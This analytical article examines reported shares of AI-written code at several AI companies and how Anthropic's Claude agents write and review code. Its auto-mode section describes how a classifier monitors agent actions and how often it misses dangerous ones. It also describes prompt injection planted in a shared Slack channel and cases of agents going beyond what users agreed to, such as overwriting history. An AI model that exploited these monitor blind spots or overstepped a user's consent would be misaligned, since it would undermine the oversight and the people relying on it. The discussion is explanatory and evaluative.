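That remainder can't be mostly handwritten. Anthropic said its average engineer's daily volume of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, the remaining tenth would be about four and a half times an engineer's 2024 daily output, and hardly anyone at Anthropic can be typing that much more than before. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, and that was the whole remainder, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or auto-generated code and gaps in attribution account for most of the remainder.

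The share is higher still for particular jobs. In its video for investors, which Willison transcribed in November, Anthropic said that Claude "ported or wrote almost 100% of the kernels" in the work to make Claude run on AMD's chips for the first time. Kernels are the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip.

Claude's share of merged lines at Anthropic passed 90% at some point between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted that AI would reach that share in three to six. The date could be slightly earlier if auto-generated code is excluded. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months. Amodei was right about the direction of Anthropic's code but about a year too early. His forecast was less accurate for code in general, at least judging by the traces of AI that Bodkin and colleagues found in public repositories.

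### How 65% fits with more than 80%

The 15-point difference between Claude's 80% and Claude Tag's 65% would be the share written by Claude Code only if the product team wrote all of Anthropic's code and both figures counted the same unit over the same period.

Anthropic has not said how much of its total code comes from the product team. The 65% is also probably a share of pull requests, while the 80% is a share of lines. In the previous section's hypothetical team, Claude Tag's pull requests were small, so 65% of pull requests made up 19% of lines. Assuming no other team used Claude Tag, the table below shows its share of all Anthropic's merged lines under different assumptions.

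| Product team's part of all merged lines | If 65% is a share of lines | If 65% of pull requests is 19% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 39% | 11% |

If Claude writes 80% of the company's lines of code, its tools other than Claude Tag, chiefly Claude Code, would account for between 41% and 74% of all lines, several times the 15% obtained by subtracting 65% from 80%. Those numbers would be lower if other teams also used Claude Tag. They are not estimates of the real share, but their wide range shows that little can be inferred from the two published percentages about how the work is divided between the tools.

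The 65% figure covers only code created by Claude Tag. With Claude Code's work added, Claude's total share of the product team's code could easily be above the company's average, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the team relies on AI less than the rest of Anthropic.

The unit is also unclear because Anthropic began replacing pull requests with "change requests" in late May, in a new review system called Antique. Willison reproduces Anthropic's chart of changes merged each day into its main codebase, which shows change requests overtaking pull requests in mid-June and almost fully replacing them by mid-July. When Wu spoke of "product PRs" on 23 June and again on 1 July, most changes in that codebase were no longer pull requests in the strict sense. She probably meant both kinds. If she meant only pull requests in the strict sense, her 65% was a share of a small and shrinking category.

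### The incentive to report high figures

Anthropic sells coding tools, so every high percentage it reports also advertises its products. It was also preparing to sell shares, and announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). It published the report with the 80% figure three days later, and Fortune (2026) pointed out the timing.

The share also supports Anthropic's case to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Evidence that Claude already does most of the coding therefore benefits Anthropic.

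The law, however, discourages false statements in a filing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, once a registration statement takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue if it misstates a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. An investor who sued over a blog post or an interview would generally have to show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for the evidence behind a sentence like the one about September, so the figure of more than 90% is unlikely to be invented or carelessly wrong.

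The threat of a lawsuit does much less to prevent vagueness. A company can choose the unit, the month and the rule for mixed authorship that give the highest number, and the resulting claim is hard to challenge in court if it is true on a reasonable reading. The SEC does not check the number either. On the cover of the amended filing, Anthropic states that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and that the information is incomplete and may change. Anthropic also has a legal reason to disclose the figure prominently. Companies protect themselves from later lawsuits by describing their risks fully, and the figure appears alongside a warning that AI-assisted development could speed up faster than Anthropic can measure.

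The June report is therefore better for understanding what Anthropic counts, while the filing gives stronger assurance that the number is true. Statements in interviews and on social media are weaker in both respects, and their figures have so far tended to be higher. The speakers were not necessarily misleading anyone, since people who watch Claude write scripts all day will naturally include the scripts. The 65% for Claude Tag is also loosely defined and comes from a sales announcement, and it would be more likely to fall than rise if Anthropic recounted it in merged lines.

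## What other AI companies say about AI-written code

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each given a figure for how much of their code AI writes, and Meta has set a target for its engineers. None of them has defined its number as clearly as Anthropic defined its figure for merged lines.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code there at 75%, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). For Microsoft, people still quote an estimate of 20 to 30% that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a year earlier, reported in The Express Tribune's *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft's code*. Meta's chief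 executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in summer 2026 that AI was speeding up software development but did not say by how much, according to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*.

| Company | Date | Figure | Unit | Scope | Human approval in the definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | about 80% | not stated | the company's code | not mentioned | The Next Web |
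| Google | April 2026 | 75% | not stated | all new code | yes | Kanchwala |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20 to 30% | not stated | code in its repositories, or in some projects | not mentioned | The Express Tribune |
| Meta | Summer 2026 | none | none | none | none | Channel Insider |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 65% | code or pull requests | product team, Claude Tag only | not mentioned | Anthropic's launch post |
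| Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% | merged lines | whole company, all forms of Claude | not mentioned | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 90% | "contributions", probably lines | whole company, all forms of Claude | not mentioned | Europa Press |

### How Google counts

Google has the longest public series of such figures. Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted" (quoted in Futurism). Kanchwala gives around 30% for 2025, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 50% for autumn 2025.

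In June 2024, two Google engineers, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, reported on the company's research blog that AI suggestions accounted for about 50% of the characters that programmers either accepted from those suggestions or typed by hand. The figure covered only code completion, or autocomplete.

Pichai's figure four months later was only about half as large, although engineers were surely not using AI less. He was probably dividing by a bigger total, but this is a guess because he gave no formula. The earlier formula leaves out code that engineers paste in and code that ordinary programs generate. If engineers accept 1,000 characters from AI, type 1,000 and add 2,000 by pasting or by running such a program, AI's share is 50% by that formula but 25% of all the new code.

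The 2024 formula also does not suit coding agents, which edit files directly instead of offering suggestions to a person typing. When Pichai announced the 75%, he said Google was moving to "agentic workflows", so the company has presumably changed how it calculates the figure since 2024. Some of the rise from 25% to 75% could come from that change, though hardly all of it.

On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that "coding agents" wrote about 50% of "our code", according to Computer Weekly. Taken literally, her figure differs from Pichai's 50% of new code because it leaves out autocomplete and includes old code, but more likely she was loosely repeating his.

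Google is the only company in the table whose statement mentions human approval. Pichai may have meant that Google counts only the AI code that engineers approve, or he may have been describing what happens to AI code. The difference hardly matters if Google counts only code that enters its codebase, since engineers would have to approve that code anyway. Either way, the figure probably excludes the throwaway scripts that raise some of Anthropic's looser figures.

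### What OpenAI has said about Codex

Brockman did not say what his 80% was a percentage of, and he added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. According to The Next Web, he might have meant that AI writes 80% of the lines OpenAI commits to its codebase, or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work, for example by completing a line or writing a draft that an engineer revises. The Next Web thinks his remark fits the second reading better, but it fits at least as well with Brockman estimating the figure without a measurement.

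Earlier in April, Brockman had used the same number for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could handle, which he said had risen from about 20% to about 80% in December 2025. That share differs from the share of code models write, because engineers may not give a model every task it can do, and some tasks need far more code than others.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that almost all new code at the company "is written by Codex users", as quoted in techyes.pages.dev's *Sam Altman*, a copy of a post by The Verge. His statement doesn't give the share of code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its users may still type much of their code themselves.

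Altman's statement could be true even if Codex wrote little of OpenAI's code. Romain Huet of OpenAI said that more than 92% of technical staff used Codex, and that engineers who used it merged about 70% more pull requests, according to a write-up of a talk on OpenAI's forum. If 92% of engineers use Codex and each merges 70% more pull requests than a colleague who doesn't, Codex users merge about 95% of all pull requests, even if Codex wrote only one line in each.

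Huet also said that Codex reviews every internal pull request. If Brockman had counted every kind of AI involvement, including review, his figure would have been 100% instead of 80%.

OpenAI's highest percentage does not measure authorship either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens generated inside the company each week. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Since AI models produce all output tokens, the percentage compares Codex with OpenAI's other AI tools and excludes anything people type.

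OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, contains the company's latest internal measurements. Its headings include lines of code changed, research experiments, and the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. They do not include the share of code written by AI.

### Microsoft's old estimate and Meta's target

Nadella made his estimate on stage with Zuckerberg at a Meta conference, and two reports of it differ by a word that changes its scope. In The Express Tribune's version, he says that software probably wrote 20 to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories "and some of our projects", so the estimate covers the whole company, and perhaps some projects that AI wrote entirely. In thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written*, a copy of another post by The Verge, he says "in some of our projects", which limits the estimate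 to those projects. The Verge added that it was unclear how Microsoft measured the share or how much code was involved.

Nadella also spoke of the code "inside of our repos today", by which he probably meant recent code. The phrase would normally mean all of Microsoft's code, including what its engineers wrote decades ago, but he almost certainly did not mean that. In a codebase that grows by 10% a year and keeps its old code, AI would need more than two years to write 20% of the total, even if it wrote every new line.

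Later articles have misdated the estimate or left out its date. In May 2026, the Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* said Nadella had revealed the 30% figure "earlier this year". Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* repeated the figure without a date. Comparing it with figures from 2026 makes Microsoft look much further behind than the evidence supports.

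Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. This 65% is a share of engineers, not of code. If all engineers wrote the same amount and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could reach the target with AI involved in just under half of its code. If the others also used AI heavily, the share of code involving AI could be above 90%.

A target can also distort the measurement, because an engineer whose manager checks this number has a reason to run a finished change through an AI tool so that it counts as AI-written. The Next Web cites machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that companies typically produce internal AI productivity numbers to meet adoption targets, and that outsiders can't audit them.

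### What individual engineers say

Some of the highest percentages describe one person's work, not an average across many people. In January 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts on X under the pseudonym Roon wrote "100%, I don't write code anymore" when someone asked how much of his coding AI did. Nolan reported this alongside Boris Cherny's statement that Claude wrote all of his own code. People who have stopped writing code are also more likely to announce it than people who still write half of theirs.

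Cherny also estimated the share of AI-written code across the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson told Nolan it was 70 to 90%. Cherny is an expert on Claude Code, but he works among its heaviest users and may have generalised from them.

One prolific engineer can noticeably raise a team's share of AI-written code when it is measured in pull requests. Cherny said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Suppose an engineer like him merges 25 in a day, while nine colleagues merge three each, all written by hand. AI has then written 48% of the team's pull requests that day.

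### Which figures can be compared

Google's 75% and Anthropic's figure of more than 80% are the most comparable pair. They date from April and May 2026 and cover new code accepted across each company. But the gap between them is too small to interpret, because Google has not said what unit it measures. In the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied that spring, AI's share of merged lines was four points higher than its share of merged pull requests. Anthropic also includes auto-generated code in its total, which lowers Claude's share. If Google excludes such code, the gap would be wider if both companies counted the same way.

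OpenAI's 80% is almost the same as Anthropic's figure for May, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic measured merged lines and Brockman's number may not be based on a measurement. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that people at both companies believe AI writes most of their code.

Comparing Google's figures with one another gives a rough record of growth. The same is true of Anthropic's figures for May and September, if "contributions" means lines of code.

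The 65% for Claude Tag cannot be compared with any company-wide figure, because it excludes code the product team writes with Claude Code. Google has not published an equivalent figure, which would be the share of one engineering group's code that one of its agents creates. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has reported that AI generates 65% of its new code. Snap's figure matches Claude Tag's 65% and Meta's target by coincidence.

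### What could make the real shares differ

AI companies probably have AI write more of their code than most other software developers do. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is below the 50% that Google reported for that autumn, even though Google's definition is narrower.

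The share is much lower in public code, though it is measured in pull requests, a different unit. According to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), agents were named as co-authors of 10% of pull requests to a million open-source repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. Like the counts by Bodkin and colleagues, this is a minimum.

One reason for the difference is that employees of AI companies use their employers' products. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's staff now use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web. They get the tool free, can ask its developers for help, and have an employer that wants it to succeed. The Miami Herald reported that the Microsoft division responsible for Windows and Office was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences by 30 June 2026 and moving its engineers to GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft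 owns. Google's engineers mostly use its Gemini models, although The Decoder noted that some staff at Google DeepMind, its AI research lab, may use Claude Code. When a company's engineers mostly use its own tool, the share of its code that AI writes depends partly on how good that tool is.

The age and size of a codebase can also raise or lower the share. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes the head of the startup investor Y Combinator as saying that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the startups it backed in winter 2025. Those companies had hardly any old code. In a large, old codebase, an agent has more to learn before it can change anything safely, and a mistake can affect more products.

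Old code also creates a lot of work that suits agents, such as moving a program to a newer language or reorganising it without changing what it does. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that a team working on Google's Chrome browser was on course to finish two years of such work in three months. Projects like this, including the rewrite of Bun, can raise the share of a company's code that AI writes. Startups have little need for them.

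Research code could also explain part of the gap. Researchers write many short programs to run an experiment or plot its results, and a bug in one of these usually matters less than a bug in a product. As a hypothetical example, AI writes 95% of the research code and 70% of the product code at each of two companies. If research makes up 40% of all code at one company and 20% at the other, AI writes 80% of the code at the first and 75% at the second. These shares match the figures for OpenAI and Google, even though engineers doing the same job in the example rely on AI equally at both companies.

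### Why ranking the companies fails

Anthropic's three figures in the table rank first, second and fifth from highest to lowest, so its position depends on which one is used. OpenAI ranks third and Google fourth.

The companies' order could be due solely to the different dates of their figures. Google's share rose by 25 points in roughly the six months before April 2026, or about four points a month. At that pace it would have passed 90% in August, a month before the period covered by Anthropic's figure of more than 90%. This is not an estimate for Google, because growth has to slow as a share approaches 100%, but a five-month gap between figures is clearly too long to ignore. Microsoft's figure is 17 months older than Anthropic's latest.

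A high share of AI-written code is also poor evidence that a company has the best coding tools. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pichai conceded in July 2026, three months after he announced the 75% figure, that Google needed to improve at coding. In June, 404 Media reported that many Google engineers disagreed with management about how useful the company's AI coding tools were, and 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026) relayed the report in Chinese.

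Pichai did not give a percentage in his prepared remarks to investors in July. In October he said that measuring the share of AI-written code was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. His view is reasonable, because a share that is already at 75% can rise by only a third, however much the tools improve. The timing also suits Google, since Anthropic was by then reporting a higher number.

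## How Anthropic's product code is written and reviewed

### From a bug report to a pull request

Claude Tag can fix bugs without a separate request for each one if it has a standing instruction to watch a channel for bug reports. It finds the cause of the bug, opens a pull request with a fix and tags the engineer who last changed that code, who is likely to know whether the fix makes sense.

Anthropic's customer guide *Fix bugs* says Claude Tag can also reproduce the bug and keep correcting its change until the automated tests pass. The pull request starts as a draft. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

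Claude opens these pull requests under its own GitHub identity, not an engineer's. If the internal version does the same, Anthropic could have calculated the 65% figure just by counting the pull requests from that account.

Claude's separate identity may also affect how many people check a change. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so if a team requires approval and an engineer opens a pull request in their own name after using Claude Code, a colleague has to approve it. If the engineer asks Claude Tag for the same change instead, the engineer is not its author and could approve it alone, unless the team has a rule against this.

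In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, published on Anthropic's developer blog, Osmani (2026) writes that an agent commonly handles failed tests, review comments and merge conflicts on the Claude Code team's open pull requests. By the time a pull request's author returns to it, the agent may already have fixed a problem that a reviewer found.

Boris Cherny's team set up a Slack channel where Claude does routine maintenance on Anthropic's apps every day without waiting for bug reports, according to *An Alarm Clock and an Acceptance Check Can Maintain a Codebase* (2026), a commentary on his account of the experiment. One routine removes unused code. Claude deletes code that the program can never reach. When it is unsure about a piece of code, it adds logging on the first day, checks the logs on the second, and opens a pull request to delete the code if it did not run. When the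 results are poor, the team has Claude rewrite the routine's instructions for the next day.

Over several weeks these routines opened 388 pull requests, and the team had merged 180 of them, or 46%, when Cherny reported the results. The team may have rejected the other 208 or not got to them yet. The 46% is far below the 91.4% merge rate for Claude's pull requests in public repositories, so the difference between opening and merging pull requests could matter more inside Anthropic than the public rate suggests. If Claude Tag opened 65% of the product team's pull requests, and the team merged 46% of those and 91.4% of everyone else's, Claude Tag would account for just under half of the merged pull requests. Its real merge rate is probably higher, since speculative clean-up is easier to turn down than a fix for a bug that someone reported.

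### How several people build a feature

A new feature involves more people because someone has to decide how it should work. In Cat Wu's example, a feature passes from her to a designer and then to an engineer. All three steer the same session, so the designer can continue from Wu's request instead of explaining the feature again. Wu also asks for a screen recording, which lets the designer judge the result without running the code.

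Wu told Willison that a large percentage of the team's sessions now involve more than one person. The team is still working out the etiquette of steering a session together, and people mostly copy what they see their colleagues do. Thariq Shihipar thinks working in front of colleagues reduces sloppy work, because people learn from one another how to use Claude well.

In the product video that GoTranscript transcribed, nobody writes a specification, and the narrator mentions no review before Claude lands the change. The video is a short advertisement, so the omission is only weak evidence that no review took place.

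### What stays with Claude Code

Wu reserves complex tasks for Claude Code, where an engineer works with the agent and corrects it along the way. Claude Tag suits work that it can start and largely finish by itself, such as fixing bugs in features an engineer is responsible for.

This division of work probably means that Claude Tag opens many small pull requests while Claude Code produces fewer, larger ones, though Anthropic has not published their sizes. A standing instruction can produce a separate pull request for every bug report, and most bug fixes change only a few lines. A difficult task in Claude Code might take an engineer all day and end in a single pull request. But Claude Tag also builds whole features, and engineers often split a large change into several pull requests to make it easier to review.

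### Auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. That would not work for Claude Tag, which may respond to a bug report when nobody is watching. Both tools can instead use auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, judges the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's staff began using auto mode in January 2026, and customers got it on 24 March. Wu said almost everyone at the company uses it.

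Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent may read and search files without a check, since this changes nothing, and may edit files inside the project, because engineers can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and can allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person.

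Anthropic measured how often the classifier was wrong on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

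The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% rate is the most realistic measure of the remaining risk, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Mistakes like this might be more common in a shared Slack channel, where several people give instructions and it is less clear who has agreed to what. Anthropic tested Claude Code, so its results don't show whether they are.

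People are not necessarily better than automated checks at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

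The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they were probably less careful than an engineer at work. The gap is still large enough to suggest that auto mode is safer than approving commands out of habit. It doesn't show that auto mode is safer than having an expert read every command, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

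Shihipar told Willison that auto mode is the reason Claude Tag is so good. Auto mode lets it work unattended and also addresses prompt injection, a security problem that is worse in a shared tool. For example, an attacker could post a message containing instructions for Claude in a company's customer feedback channel. Auto mode scans what Claude reads for such instructions and warns it, and the classifier then checks what Claude tries to do.

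Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even without permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result.

Auto mode does not check code quality. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, so an ordinary bug can reach the pull request, where only tests and review can catch it.

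### Who reviews a change

An AI reviewer reads every pull request first. Anthropic began selling a version of it in March 2026, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes it as the system the company runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. By July, Shihipar said it ran on all of them and often did most of the review.

The reviewer is a group of agents that read the change and the surrounding code in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem. A further step checks the suspected bugs against how the code behaves, to discard false alarms. The system ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs a customer $15 to $25.

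In Anthropic's internal use, the reviewer found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. It found more problems per line in the small pull requests, with more than one per 100 lines compared with fewer than 0.75 in the large ones. If Claude Tag mainly makes small changes, their size alone is not a reason to skip review. In one case, a single changed line would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

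Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. This suggests that the reviewer raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

Important parts of the code also have a code owner, a named engineer who must approve any pull request that touches them. Shihipar gave the example of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. Wu said code owners manually review all of the most critical changes to the core of Claude Code and of Anthropic's other products. For a complicated change, the author sometimes prepares a separate explanation to help colleagues review it.

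Wu said that the AI reviewer "increasingly" does the full review of changes to the "outer layers" of the products, with no person reading the code. She did not specify which files count as outer layers or how many of Claude Tag's pull requests fall there, so the 65% includes an unknown number of changes that no person reviewed.

Cherny had described a stricter system about three weeks earlier. He said that Claude does the review but a human still approves (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). Both accounts could be accurate if someone approves outer-layer changes without reading them, or if Cherny was describing the usual rule and Wu the exceptions. Some small, mechanical changes also get human review. All 180 pull requests that Cherny's team merged in the maintenance experiment had passed both an automated and a human review.

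### How the team came to trust the reviewer

Wu said it took more than six months to reach this point, so the process must have begun by about the end of 2025. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked at how well the AI reviewer did on particular files, and stopped requiring a person to review changes to those where it was catching 100% of the issues.

After an incident, meaning a failure that affects users, the team finds the pull requests that caused it, works out how the reviewer could have caught the problem, and adds those pull requests to a set of test cases. Later versions of the reviewer have to keep catching these problems. Before switching to a new model, the team runs the whole set to make sure the new model does better than the old one.

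This is a sensible way to build trust, but the 100% can only refer to known issues. While people still read the files, they can notice what the AI reviewer missed. Once they stop, a missed bug may stay hidden until it causes an incident or a user complains. The evidence for trusting the reviewer therefore weakens just as the team starts to depend on it, unless people keep checking a random sample.

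Anthropic's reviews and tests missed a bug in a change released on 26 March 2026. The change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

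Anthropic then ran the AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic afterwards let the reviewer read additional repositories. The test shows that a better model with more context can catch a bug people missed, but it is a single case, and Anthropic chose it because it already knew there was a bug to find.

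### What automated review would have caught

Anthropic has published one broader test, in which it ran the automated reviewer on past changes to its codebase. *When AI builds itself* reports that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached users.

That is an improvement, because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic did not report how many incidents it examined, which model it used or how many false alarms the reviewer raised on the same changes.

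The finding supports adding automated review to human review. It is much weaker evidence on whether automated review can replace human review, because the test covered only bugs that human reviewers had missed. Suppose a company's code contains 100 serious bugs, of which human reviewers catch 80 and the other 20 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 20 would reduce incidents to about 13. If the company then stopped human review, the AI would have to catch at least 73 of the 80 bugs that people used to catch to keep incidents at 20. It might well do so, but Anthropic's test did not include bugs that human reviewers had caught.

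A week after Anthropic published this result, Lichtenberg quoted Cherny as saying that the team of Claudes that reviews code catches "pretty much every bug". Lichtenberg was sceptical of the words "pretty much". Cherny may have been thinking of everyday bugs, which are easier to find than the ones that cause incidents, but the measured result is better evidence than his remark.

### Should Claude check Claude?

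The best argument for taking people out of code review is that they often weren't reviewing very closely. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the AI reviewer. Some changes need no comment, but the increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing many problems. Engineers were also producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and human attention had become a bottleneck.

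By October 2026, the Claude Code team had an explicit goal of minimizing human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (removals of merged changes), according to Wang and colleagues' *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). These measures are useful because they count actual failures, but they can miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to understand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. That is common in large projects, but it matters more when people also read less of the code.

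Soon after the AI reviewer went on sale, a user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that Claude was both writing and reviewing the code, which the user thought did not meet even a minimum safety standard. The concern is that Claude might make the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose Claude writes 100 bugs and a reviewer normally misses 10% of them. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that caused 30 of the bugs, it will miss those 30 and 10% of the other 70, for a total of 37 instead of 10.

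The overlap in blind spots is clearly not complete. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the company published its review figures in March, so many of the problems the reviewer found must have been in Claude's own work. But the figures can't show how many bugs Claude missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it. Human reviewers share blind spots with one another too, but theirs are less likely to match Claude's.

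Anthropic's answer is that the reviewer's opinion is only one of several checks. The team has built an environment where Claude can operate and test Claude Code, and Shihipar said the team tries to have a test for anything that fails. Tests are the most convincing of these checks because a program that crashes does so regardless of which model wrote it. They are less independent if Claude also writes them, since it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. The remaining safeguards are the collection of past incidents and the code owners, who still review the changes that could do the most harm.

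Writing and review can now alternate for a long time without a person. InfoQ cites a case from the team's October post in which a pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The post also has a section headed "You land it, you own it". That principle is hard to apply when Claude Tag lands the change, unless the person who asked for the change takes responsibility for it.

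Anthropic has since begun to offer customers a similar arrangement. In March it told them that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". In November it was selling Claude Ship, which reviews and fixes pull requests and applies a team's approval policy. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reports that Claude Ship can also approve them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team's own process likewise bases the need for human approval on risk.

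## What the share says about productivity and quality

If Claude Tag creates 65% of a team's code, the engineers write the other 35%. That would make them nearly three times as fast (1 ÷ 0.35 is about 2.9) only if they did nothing but write code, spent no time on the code that AI writes for them, and would have written all the same code without AI.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers also decide what to build, talk to colleagues, review changes and investigate failures. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain from speeding up one part of a job:

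speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Here *f* is the part of working time that AI accelerates, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an engineer spends half their time writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 55, with 5 hours for the code and 50 for everything else, so the speed-up is about 1.8. Even if the code took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.

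The AI-written share measures output, but the formula uses working time, so the share is neither *f* nor *k*. To convert the share into working time, an outsider would have to know how long engineers used to spend writing code and how long they now spend directing and checking the AI. The table below assumes that writing code used to take half their time and that the amount of code has not changed.

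| AI-written share | Speed-up if AI code takes no human time | Speed-up if AI code takes half as long as writing it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

If directing and checking the AI took longer than writing the code by hand, a higher share would make the engineers slower.

The gain can also be bigger than in the table, because AI does more than write code. Claude Tag investigates bug reports and Claude reviews pull requests, jobs that engineers used to do in the half of their time they didn't spend writing code. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster, the total speed-up would be about 3.6 times.

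*When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to Anthropic, using human review as its example of a bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. In a hypothetical case, an engineer's 100 hours consist of 50 hours of coding, 20 of reviewing and 30 of other work. AI cuts the coding to 5 hours, but the extra code raises the reviewing to 30. The work now takes 65 hours, so it is about 1.5 times as fast, instead of the 1.8 times it would be if reviewing still took 20 hours. Anthropic therefore has a lot to gain from letting Claude do more of the review.

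### Code that nobody would have written by hand

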